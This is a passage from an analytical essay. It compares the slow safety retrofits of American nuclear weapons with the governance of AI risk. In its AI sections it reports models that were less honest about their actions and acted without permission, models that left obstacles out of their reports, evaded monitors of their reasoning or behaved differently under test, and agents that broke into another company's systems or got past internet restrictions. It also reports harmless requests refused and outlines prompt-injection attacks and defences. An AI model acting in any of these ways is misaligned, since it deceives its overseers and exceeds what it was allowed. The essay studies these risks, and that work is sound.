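Changes can also create new faults, like the one that made many W47 warheads duds. Stevens describes a mechanism, probably the one that failed in the W47, that had worked in development tests in ordinary air. Inside the sealed weapon, where there was no oxygen, its sliding metal surfaces became too hard for its spring-driven motor to move. The Navy had to accept a costly retrofit and, Stevens writes, "did not soon forgive the errors". Any retrofit also means moving and opening live weapons, which is risky.

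Finally, waiting avoided much of the expense of making the stockpile safer. The Los Alamos Study Group estimated that bringing the whole 1990 stockpile up to the panel's recommendations would have taken dozens of underground tests and tens of billions of dollars. Instead, arms reductions removed many of the least safe weapons within a few years. Harold Smith, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic weapons, told Congress in 1994 that the stockpile was becoming safer "simply because we are retiring older weapons".

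The deterrence argument applies to keeping a weapon on alert, but not to leaving out a strong link, since including one might produce only a few extra duds per 1,000 weapons. The argument also treats accidents and wars as separate events, although a nuclear explosion at an air base during a crisis could look like an attack. If 1% of such accidents started a war, the expected harm from an accident would be 11 times as large, and the weapon would have to lower the yearly chance of war by about one in 9,000 to offset it.

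The W47 is a good reason to test a safety device under realistic conditions before installing it, but it does not explain a decade of waiting for ENDS, which Sandia had tested and new bombs already carried. Retiring the older weapons may have made the delay turn out well, but that does not make waiting a good decision, because no official in 1979 could have known that the Cold War would end within about a decade.

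### How much the clean record proves

The record itself is the most persuasive argument for delay, and it is weaker than it looks. Donnell's count is 32 serious accidents with no nuclear explosion. Suppose that each accident had the same chance p of causing one, and that the outcomes were independent. The chance of seeing no explosion in 32 accidents is then (1 − p)³². The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

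p = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09

The record is therefore compatible with any risk up to about 9% per accident, nearly 90,000 times the Walske limit of one in a million. This is an upper bound, and the real risk may have been far lower.

The accidents were not alike, however. Some of the early ones involved weapons with separate cores, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion. If only 16 of the 32 involved sealed weapons, the upper bound rises to about 17%. Several accidents also involved more than one weapon. Four bombs in the same burning aircraft are not independent trials, but even counting 100 separate weapons would lower the bound only to about 3%, which is still far above one in a million.

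Some early estimates of the risk were alarming. Weaver cites a military study that gives a figure of one in five per decade for the chance of a hydrogen bomb going off by accident once crews loaded the weapons onto aircraft. He does not explain whether this was a forecast or a level of risk considered tolerable. At that rate, there would still have been a 51% chance (0.8³) of three decades passing without an explosion, so the absence of accidental explosions does not rule out the figure, though it does rule out the study's figure of 100% per decade for atomic bombs.

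Military spokesmen nevertheless treated the absence of an explosion as proof that the weapons were safe. After Palomares, one statement described an accidental nuclear explosion as "essentially impossible". Weaver responds by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote that in Russian roulette a safe first shot "is little comfort for the next". Feynman was writing about the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after a series of successful flights.

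### How a small yearly risk adds up

Delay matters because the risk recurs every year. If the chance of an accident is h per year and stays the same, the chance of at least one accident in T years is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

About 16 years passed between the Fowler letter and the removal of the SRAM-A from alert. At an illustrative risk of 1% a year, the chance of an accident over that time is about 15%. The next table compares this with a four-year delay, roughly the time the Defense Department took to answer the letter.

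| Yearly risk | Chance of an accident in 4 years | Chance in 16 years | Added by the longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 10.9 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.2 percentage points |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.12 percentage points |

No one knows which row is closest to the truth, and the risk changed over time as the Air Force improved its firefighting and retired some weapons. The formula also shows the value of temporary measures, which Fowler's letter had requested along with a hardware fix. Suppose the yearly risk is 1%. If officials immediately restrict alerts in a way that removes 90% of it, the 16-year risk is only 1.6%, even if they never install a hardware fix. If they instead install a perfect hardware fix after four years, with no restrictions in the meantime, the 16-year risk is 3.9%.

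### Which delays were justified

Delay was easiest to justify for artillery shells and submarine missiles, where insensitive explosive would have reduced military performance. The Navy's caution about coded locks was also reasonable, and so was the decision not to put fire-resistant pits in more weapons once the bombers were off alert.

The delay in retrofitting ENDS is harder to defend. A year or two of study was sensible, but the 1979 policy was to wait for replacement weapons, even though the government had recently cancelled the bomb that was supposed to be one. The Minuteman delay was also hard to justify once it was clear that the launch order could carry the code.

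Keeping the SRAM-A on alert was the least justified delay, at least by the late 1980s, because the remedy was available immediately and both departments had acknowledged the problem. The military case for the alerts was probably better in the 1970s, although the Defense Department could still have tried Fowler's limits on them. The House Armed Services Committee panel did not accept luck as a justification and warned against complacency in any system, "no matter how successful—and lucky" it had been.

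### Perrow, Sagan and high-reliability organisations

People who defend delay usually assume that trained people following strict rules can keep an imperfect weapon safe. Sociologists and political scientists have debated this assumption since the 1980s.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. Small failures in them combine in ways nobody foresaw, and one leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device can interact with the others and may encourage people to take more risks.

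A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that ran dangerous operations with very few failures, such as air traffic control and Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their success to backup people and equipment, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first.

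The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces had money, discipline and a strong reason to avoid accidents, so the Berkeley group's theory should have fit them well. Sagan instead found a long series of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. The Thule crash was one of his examples. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near the base to check whether a loss of contact with the early-warning radar there meant a Soviet attack. But the bomber could have crashed into the radar, or one of its bombs could have exploded nearby, and either accident might have been mistaken for a Soviet attack. Sagan also argued that military units tend to hide mistakes to avoid blame, which makes it hard for an organisation to learn from them.

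La Porte objected that his group had tried to explain how some organisations perform unusually well, and had never claimed that any could be free of failure. His reply is fair, but it makes the group's findings a weak basis for leaving a known defect in a nuclear weapon unfixed, since a single failure there may be intolerable.

A fire in a Minuteman silo in Wyoming in 2008 looks like the kind of accident Perrow had in mind. According to Weaver, the power had been interrupted, a battery charger was leaking hydrogen and little fresh air was circulating. A flammable shotgun case was nearby, and crews had used a lot of duct tape on the missile's cables. Although none of these was especially alarming alone, together they caused a brief but serious fire. It didn't damage the warhead, and nobody knew about it until a maintenance crew came to check a faulty sensor five days later.

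Both theories are compatible with a record of 32 accidents and no nuclear explosion. The evidence about learning favours Sagan. In the 1950s Carlson struggled to get accident records from the services, and Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that crews had installed retrofits. But Perrow's pessimism about safety devices does not fit ENDS very well, because the weak link in ENDS makes the weapon's behaviour in a fire easier to predict without anyone having to act. Whichever theory is right, relying on procedures for decades was a poor substitute for such a device.

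### The cases that left no record

Most of the known cases are ones that somebody fought over and later wrote about. Stevens recorded the disputes he knew, and the House panel investigated weapons that were already controversial. Quick, uncontroversial repairs are less well documented. Stevens mentions that the W72 recall in 1972 was at least the fifth time the weapons laboratories had admitted a safety fault in their own designs, and most of these cases are little known.

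This can make delay look much more common than it was. Suppose officials handled 80 of 100 warnings quickly and 20 slowly, and historians later learned of 10% of the quick cases and 90% of the slow ones. They would know of 8 quick cases and 18 slow ones, so 69% of the known cases would involve delay, compared with 20% of all cases. The table at the start of this section therefore cannot give an average delay for nuclear safety warnings.

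Other gaps probably make the record look better than it was. In the 1960s Tom Brumleve, a safety specialist at Sandia, wrote a memorandum called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He pointed out that Sandia had far more people working on whether weapons would go off when ordered than on whether they would stay safe. Managers feared that the memorandum would damage the laboratory's influence, so they recalled it and kept a single copy on file. It still led to a debate inside Sandia, and it is known because Stevens described it. A warning that an engineer decided not to write down, or that a manager stopped earlier, would not appear in any history.

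False alarms are missing too. Some engineers must have raised concerns that turned out to be wrong, and officials who waited in those cases saved money and avoided unnecessary changes. Without knowing how many such cases there were, nobody can calculate how often it was right to doubt a new warning.

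## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

The nuclear record covers one country's weapons and mostly the warnings that people argued over. Artificial intelligence (AI) also differs from nuclear weapons in that it is software that private companies build and sell for many purposes. The record still helps explain why organisations leave a known risk in place, but it is a poor guide to how long a fix should take. Companies can correct some AI faults in days, nobody may be able to correct others once a model is public, and the most serious risks have no tested fix.

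### The debate on the nuclear analogy

Scholars have compared AI with nuclear technology for about a decade, but seldom to study delays in adopting safeguards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four areas: early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Fitting safety devices to weapons already in service is not one of the four. The works on domestic regulation come closest, but they draw on nuclear power and other regulated industries such as aviation.

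One of those works recommends "affirmative safety", a central principle of nuclear power regulation. Developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance. The House Armed Services Committee panel proposed something similar for weapons in 1990, but the two departments left it out of their joint policy in 1991. AI researchers are therefore borrowing a rule from civilian reactors that the weapons programme did not adopt.

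Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even if the two technologies are not much alike. The comparison can supply concepts, help people avoid old mistakes, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. One study in the review concludes that rivals would also reject an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead. This defence of the analogy is sensible but modest. The nuclear record can help us judge how quickly people will deal with AI risks only if the causes of delay are similar.

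Critics think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that making a bomb requires enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, whereas the same AI system could help a scientist design a drug or a terrorist make a poison. Firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023, and governments built two. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, add that AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium that a few countries could control, and that it becomes more valuable gradually, while even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world.

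These are good arguments against copying the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They have less force against applying the lessons about organisations, since a manager can ignore an engineer's warning about software as easily as one about a bomb. Klyman and Piliero themselves borrow from weapons safety when they suggest that the United States and China share AI safety technology, as they say the Americans shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union.

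The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists. It describes the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI as "informative and incomplete". Participants thought that both technologies could cause catastrophes, but that the dangers of AI were more uncertain and changed faster. Several objected to using the Manhattan Project as a model, because the American government is not the main builder of AI and cannot manage it through secrecy and direct control. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, addressed delay more directly in a paper for the event. He argued that some of the most dangerous nuclear crises arose from poor communication and bad incentives, and that pressure to rush deployment and cut corners on testing would make AI harder to manage safely.

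Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that history offers lessons but no blueprints. She observes that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Coded locks spread similarly inside the American military, which accepted them soonest where it got something in return.

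### Usefulness against safety

The "Always/Never" problem has a close counterpart in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. An agent should act when its user wants it to and not otherwise. This is difficult because an agent is of little use if it asks permission for every step but may do damage if it never asks. In September 2026, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that an agent has to stay within the scope of its task but also avoid "laziness" when it meets an obstacle, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

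AI has a similar imbalance in what people notice. Users complain at once when a model refuses a reasonable request, whereas a harmful action that happens once in a million tasks may never appear in testing. But AI companies can watch their products in use, so they can collect far more evidence about rare failures than weapons engineers could.

### Prompt injection since 2022

Prompt injection is a weakness in which a language model treats text in the material it is working on as instructions. The model receives that material and its user's request as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An assistant that summarises emails might therefore follow an instruction that a stranger wrote in one of them. With a simple chatbot the result may be a silly answer, but an agent with access to files and payments could leak secrets or spend money.

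Riley Goodside, a specialist in writing prompts, publicly demonstrated the problem in September 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" within days. The security company Preamble says it had privately warned OpenAI that May. Developers soon tried simple defences, such as telling the model to ignore commands in the material it was processing or filtering out suspicious text. These defences reduced the number of successful attacks but could not guarantee that every attack would fail.

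Two later approaches offer better protection, but with drawbacks. In April 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to train models to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. Their model resisted many more attacks, but sometimes refused harmless requests. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a design called CaMeL, which works more like ENDS. One model turns the user's request into a plan without seeing any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but cannot act. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks steps that break a set policy, such as sending a private file to a stranger.

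CaMeL resembles the exclusion region in a warhead because it keeps stray signals away from the parts that can do harm, instead of trying to recognise every bad signal. In the revised version of the paper, it completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with its guarantees in place, while an unprotected system completed 84%. It therefore lost about 8% of the tasks that the agent could otherwise have done:

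1 − (77 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.083

That is a much larger loss than the roughly five extra duds per 1,000 weapons in the earlier strong-link example. Someone also has to write the policies, and the design is awkward for tasks where an agent must read a message before deciding what to do next.

| Step | Date | Months since the public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Goodside's demonstration | September 2022 | 0 |
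| Willison proposes separating the model that reads from the model that acts | April 2023 | 7 |
| OpenAI publishes its training method | April 2024 | 19 |
| OpenAI releases a model trained this way, GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 22 |
| First version of CaMeL | March 2025 | 30 |

By the standards of the nuclear record, this was fairly quick. But accidents and attacks differ in an important way. A fire does not adapt to the switch it is burning, while an attacker can study a defence and try again. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

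1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Most strong links lock after one wrong signal, but an attacker can keep sending emails to an AI system. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes attacks on 12 defences against prompt injection and similar manipulation. The attacks defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of them had found almost no successful attacks. Sandia's engineers were similarly surprised when they burned circuit boards that everybody had assumed were safe.

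Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. In late 2026, companies still appear to be containing it rather than solving it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several tests of its GPT-6.2 models, including one for whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, a problem closely related to prompt injection.

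Slow engineering explains little of this. Companies gave models access to email, files and web browsers while the weakness was still unfixed, because that access made the models useful. The closest nuclear parallel is the decision in the 1950s to seal the core inside the weapon before anyone had designed a safety system that could withstand a crash.

### Hosted models and released weights

Retrofitting a bomb meant taking it from a military unit and opening it up. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, and began withdrawing it three days later. ENDS had reached only about half of the stockpile after 13 years.

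Fast replacement also makes the Pentagon's 1979 policy of waiting for new weapons seem more sensible for AI. If a safer model will arrive in two months, repairing the old one may achieve little. But customers can become attached to an old model, as commanders did to old weapons. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days, after many of them complained.

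Companies can also publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy and run the model. Klyman and Piliero write that very little can stop such a model from spreading, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. The American government owned all its nuclear weapons and could recall them, even when it took years to do so. The developer of a released model does not know who has copies. It can publish a safer version within days, but people who want to misuse the model have good reason to keep the old one.

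The share of users with the safer version can therefore be a misleading measure of progress, as the share of weapons with ENDS was. If 10% of a model's use happens on downloaded copies but those copies account for half of the harm, an update that makes the hosted version completely safe would cover 90% of use and leave half of the harm in place. Some copies of a released model may never be updated, so the decision before release matters far more than it did for a bomb.

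### Competition between companies

The Navy left insensitive explosive out of the W88 because it wanted maximum range, full yield and eight warheads all at once. AI companies have a comparable requirement to keep up with their rivals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a critic's complaints about Anthropic. According to the critic, the company abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk, and commented that "you can't do safety from second place".

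This argument has some merit, because a careful company that falls far behind may lose its influence over the rest of the industry. But it could justify almost any release, because a rival is nearly always close. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. In that model, investing in safety can even increase the overall risk, because it encourages companies to deploy immature systems sooner.

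A company's requirement is easier to relax than the Navy's in one respect. A longer missile range gave submarines more ocean to hide in, regardless of what other navies did. An AI company mainly needs to avoid falling behind, so if all the leading companies slowed down equally, none would lose its place. This may be why some of them have asked for a joint slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Companies have also shown some restraint without an agreement. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training that month to improve safety.

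### Warnings inside the company that wants to deploy

Sandia's engineers could not take the SRAM-A off a bomber, but they worked for a different department from the Air Force. At an AI company, the people who find a fault usually work for the business that will profit from releasing the system. Their warnings can reach the chief executive much more directly, so a chief executive is unlikely to remain unaware of one for 15 years. But if the chief executive decides to go ahead anyway, no separate department has a duty to object.

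David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in autumn 2026. In a public statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem was one of culture as well as rules. Like Stevens, Robinson is a well-placed witness and a critic, and OpenAI's managers would probably give a different account.

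Outside reviewers provide some independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's account of the dangers of its own models. The reviewers work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers published it in October, about two months after the date of Anthropic's report. By contrast, the public did not learn about the SRAM-A until 1990, because the annual reports to the president were classified.

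A second review, in November, drew on much more inside information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. Such reviewers can publish a disagreement but cannot stop a model. The Energy Department's representative had similarly little power when he recorded his minority opinion on the SRAM-A.

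### Risks without a tested fix

In 1968 managers accepted the danger of accident conditions, and Sandia's engineers had a tested design within about four years. Nobody has an equivalent design for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They also questioned the methods behind Anthropic's report.

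Early nuclear weapons were safer while crews kept the core outside the weapon, and they lost that protection when designers sealed the core inside. Similarly, if an AI model is safe because it is not very capable, its more capable successors will lack that protection unless something else replaces it.

AI is also harder to test, because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas a circuit board burns the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Tests can make a model look better or worse behaved than it is. In one OpenAI study, models prone to guessing a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better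 in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that training may only teach models to do well on the available tests.

Peurifoy complained that the government had a good safety system and was not installing it. That criticism applies to some AI risks, such as when a company leaves out a known defence against prompt injection because it makes an agent less useful. It does not apply to misalignment, where a company can honestly say it needs more research. The better nuclear comparison for misalignment is the early 1960s, when engineers knew about the danger of crashes but had no ENDS to install. The government could still have reduced the risk then by flying fewer armed bombers.

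### How much changes during a delay

A nuclear bomb built in 1960 was much the same in 1974, so the risk from each weapon changed fairly slowly. AI changes much faster, and Klyman and Piliero note that it is also becoming much cheaper. Suppose the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of what a model can do, falls 13-fold a year. The cost after t years is the starting cost divided by 13ᵗ. The table applies this to a task that costs $10,000 at the start.

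| Delay | Fall in cost | Cost at the end of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.6-fold | about $2,800 |
| 1 year | 13-fold | about $770 |
| 2 years | 169-fold | about $59 |
| 4 years | 28,561-fold | about 35 cents |

The Defense Department took more than four years to answer the Fowler letter. During a delay that long, a dangerous AI ability that only large organisations could afford might become available to almost anyone. However, the illustration is about test scores, not danger, and costs may not keep falling this steeply. Cheaper AI also helps people defending against attacks.

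The best models are also improving faster. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, AI would advance as much during a two-year delay as it would have in four years at the earlier rate.

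The earlier calculation of how a small yearly risk adds up assumed that the risk stayed the same. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of an accident over four years is about 0.4%. If the risk instead starts at 0.1% and doubles each year, the chance is

1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992) ≈ 1.5%

If the risk doubles each year, more than half of the total risk over a delay comes from the final year, so shortening the delay by one year would do more good than it would if the risk were constant. The doubling is only an illustration, since better safeguards could make the risk of AI fall even as models become more capable.

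### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

AI companies can act quickly in some circumstances. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, in the entertainment news site TheWrap). The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

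The delay was short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the company's safety report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Shelving the earlier model therefore kept a less reliable product off the market but did not solve the underlying honesty problem.

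OpenAI's decision resembles the recall of the W72 warhead in 1972. In both cases the organisation's own engineers found the fault, its managers accepted their findings, and hardly anyone outside the organisation depended on the product yet. OpenAI could also keep selling its existing models. The case is good evidence that a company can give up a launch when its tests show a clear problem, even with competitors close behind.

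The OpenAI case is weak evidence about how governments would act. OpenAI applied its own standard, which it could have lowered, and nothing in the news reports suggests that a regulator ordered the decision. A government might have needed months to obtain the test results and establish its authority to act. The case also does not show that OpenAI would withdraw a model that millions of people were already using, which would be closer to taking the SRAM-A off alert.

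Cancelling a public launch also does not remove the risk from models a company uses internally. The Wall Street Journal reported that many of the known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved models the company never intended to release. During a cybersecurity test that summer, hundreds of its internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A week before the Astra announcement, OpenAI said it had paused training on its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions. A law that applied only when a company released a model to the public would not have covered either incident.

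## How quickly governments should act on a new AI risk

OpenAI could cancel a launch on its own authority, but a government that wants to bind every AI company usually has to pass a law first. That often takes a year or more, which is the main reason for starting before anyone has proved that a new risk is real. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Safeguards take years to spread.
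- Systems already in use are the hardest to change.
- AI changes within months.
- Governments must therefore begin preparing before they have proof of harm.

Each premise is at least partly true, but critics have good objections to all of them, and the conclusion supports some measures much better than others.

### The case for starting before there is proof

Only about half of American nuclear weapons had ENDS 13 years after the first one did, which supports the premise that safeguards spread slowly. A government needs legal authority to demand a fix to an AI model and enough expertise to check it, and it acquires both slowly. That is a reason not to wait, even though AI companies can update a hosted model in days. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major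 laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and carry out.

The early internet is an example of a system that was hard to change once people depended on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recounts its history. The internet's designers built it for a small community of trusted users. By 1976, researchers were warning that most operating systems were very hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it copied itself out of control and infected 5–10% of them within a day.

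The attack led to the first computer emergency response team, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026). But the underlying weaknesses remained. Once the internet became commercial, fixing them would have required service providers, businesses and governments to cooperate.

Rules can also become hard to change. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that regulation can freeze products and business models too early. For example, a law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", although its uses range from making decisions about customers to reading scanned text.

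Rapid progress in AI gives governments less time to act, but it also makes a detailed rule more likely to address the wrong problem. Some laws, for example, cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such thresholds miss improvements developers can now make by letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer.

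The first draft of the European Union's AI Act had a larger gap, because it lacked rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add those rules during the negotiations. Critics can fairly say the draft missed the most important development, but amending it was probably quicker than starting from nothing.

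Political opportunities can also disappear. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years 1944 to 1951, when leaders seriously discussed giving an international body control over atomic energy. Cold War tensions, secrecy and domestic politics soon weakened support for the idea. The same history is also a reason not to rush, because a government that hurries may propose something its rivals will reject.

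The most disputed step is the one from these premises to acting without proof. Bommasani and colleagues point out that some harms are predictable, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause extensive damage. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks. They add that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the American government did not require a warning on cigarette packs until 1966.

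Tobacco and fossil fuels are weak precedents for acting without evidence, because the evidence existed and companies played it down. They are better precedents for making companies disclose what they know. The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer parallel, since governments had to make decisions from forecasts, and a World Health Organization review later called February 2020 "a lost month". But people tend to remember the warnings that came true. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which uses the pandemic to argue for early action, acknowledges that other alarms proved unfounded, such as the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910.

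### The cost of acting too soon

Early rules can harm useful technology. In the 1990s the American government feared that encryption would let criminals hide their messages. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*). Court rulings and later government decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. If the restrictions had lasted, few people would have known about the benefits they had lost.

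Early rules could also protect the largest AI companies from competition. Suppose complying with a law costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 10% for one with $50 million. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller companies. New York's RAISE Act, for example, applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

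Keeping large companies from shaping the rules is harder. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators' decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply. AI regulators are vulnerable to this because developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Waiting would not remove that advantage, but a regulator with its own testers would depend less on what companies choose to tell it.

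### The evidence dilemma

Governments that act on limited evidence of a new AI risk may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Evidence arrives slowly, partly because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and partly because developers keep much of what they know private. Competition and slow institutions can delay a response even when the evidence is available. The report does not recommend specific policies.

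Better evidence would have shortened only some of the nuclear delays. The GW Regulatory Studies Center distinguishes failures to detect a danger from failures to act on a known one. Before 1969, nobody had tested what fire did to a weapon's circuit boards, so the danger went undetected. Sandia warned about the SRAM-A missile in 1974, but the government failed to act on the warning. A law that only produces more information would help much more with a problem like the circuit boards than with one like the SRAM-A.

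Still, some rules ease this dilemma by producing the missing evidence. For example, a government can require accident reports without first deciding which kind of accident is most likely. Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They propose 15 such goals and find that seven governments, including those of the United States, China and the European Union, could do much more to meet them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, also supports more transparency and reporting from leading developers.

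Some AI companies have acted on inconclusive evidence. In 2025 several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The companies treated uncertainty as a reason for protection, which is close to the burden of proof that the House Armed Services Committee panel wanted for nuclear weapons. But they did so voluntarily and chose their own tests.

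### Resilience and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should focus on resilience, meaning they should prepare society to limit the damage from AI wherever the danger comes from. Governments could help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix weaknesses that AI-assisted hackers might exploit. They could also guard against biological weapons by improving the screening of orders for synthetic biological material and tracking access to dangerous substances. Many of these measures would be worth having even if AI proved less dangerous than people fear.

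The two authors oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing and bans on releasing model weights. They argue that such policies rely on a single barrier. If someone steals a model or training becomes much cheaper, a society that relied on that barrier will have few other defences. Sandia's engineers objected similarly to bombs that depended on one switch, but they responded by adding barriers. A government can likewise invest in resilience while restricting access to the most dangerous models.

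The AI Futures Project replies that using AI for defence offers no protection if the defenders' own AI is misaligned. It also doubts that spreading powerful AI widely would help governments respond to a shock. For example, a government could tighten sanctions on terrorist groups more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

Resilience is also hard to put into practice. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American policy on it has been "underwhelming", because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Safety retrofits for nuclear weapons had the same problem. Even when it is funded, resilience may leave the original danger in place. Better firefighting at bomber bases, for example, did not make the SRAM-A itself safer.

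The two sides agree on more than this dispute suggests. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement from November 2025 by Narayanan, Kapoor and three researchers who expect much faster progress. They all want governments to make leading developers disclose their safety measures, and they support regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Since people with such different forecasts support these measures, governments have little reason to wait to learn which forecast is right before adopting them.

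### A rule for deciding whether to wait

A simple calculation can help with measures that cost more. Suppose a risk is real with probability p, and a safeguard that costs C would remove it completely. Waiting a year would show whether the risk is real. If it is, it has a chance h of causing a disaster of size D during that year, so the expected harm is hD.

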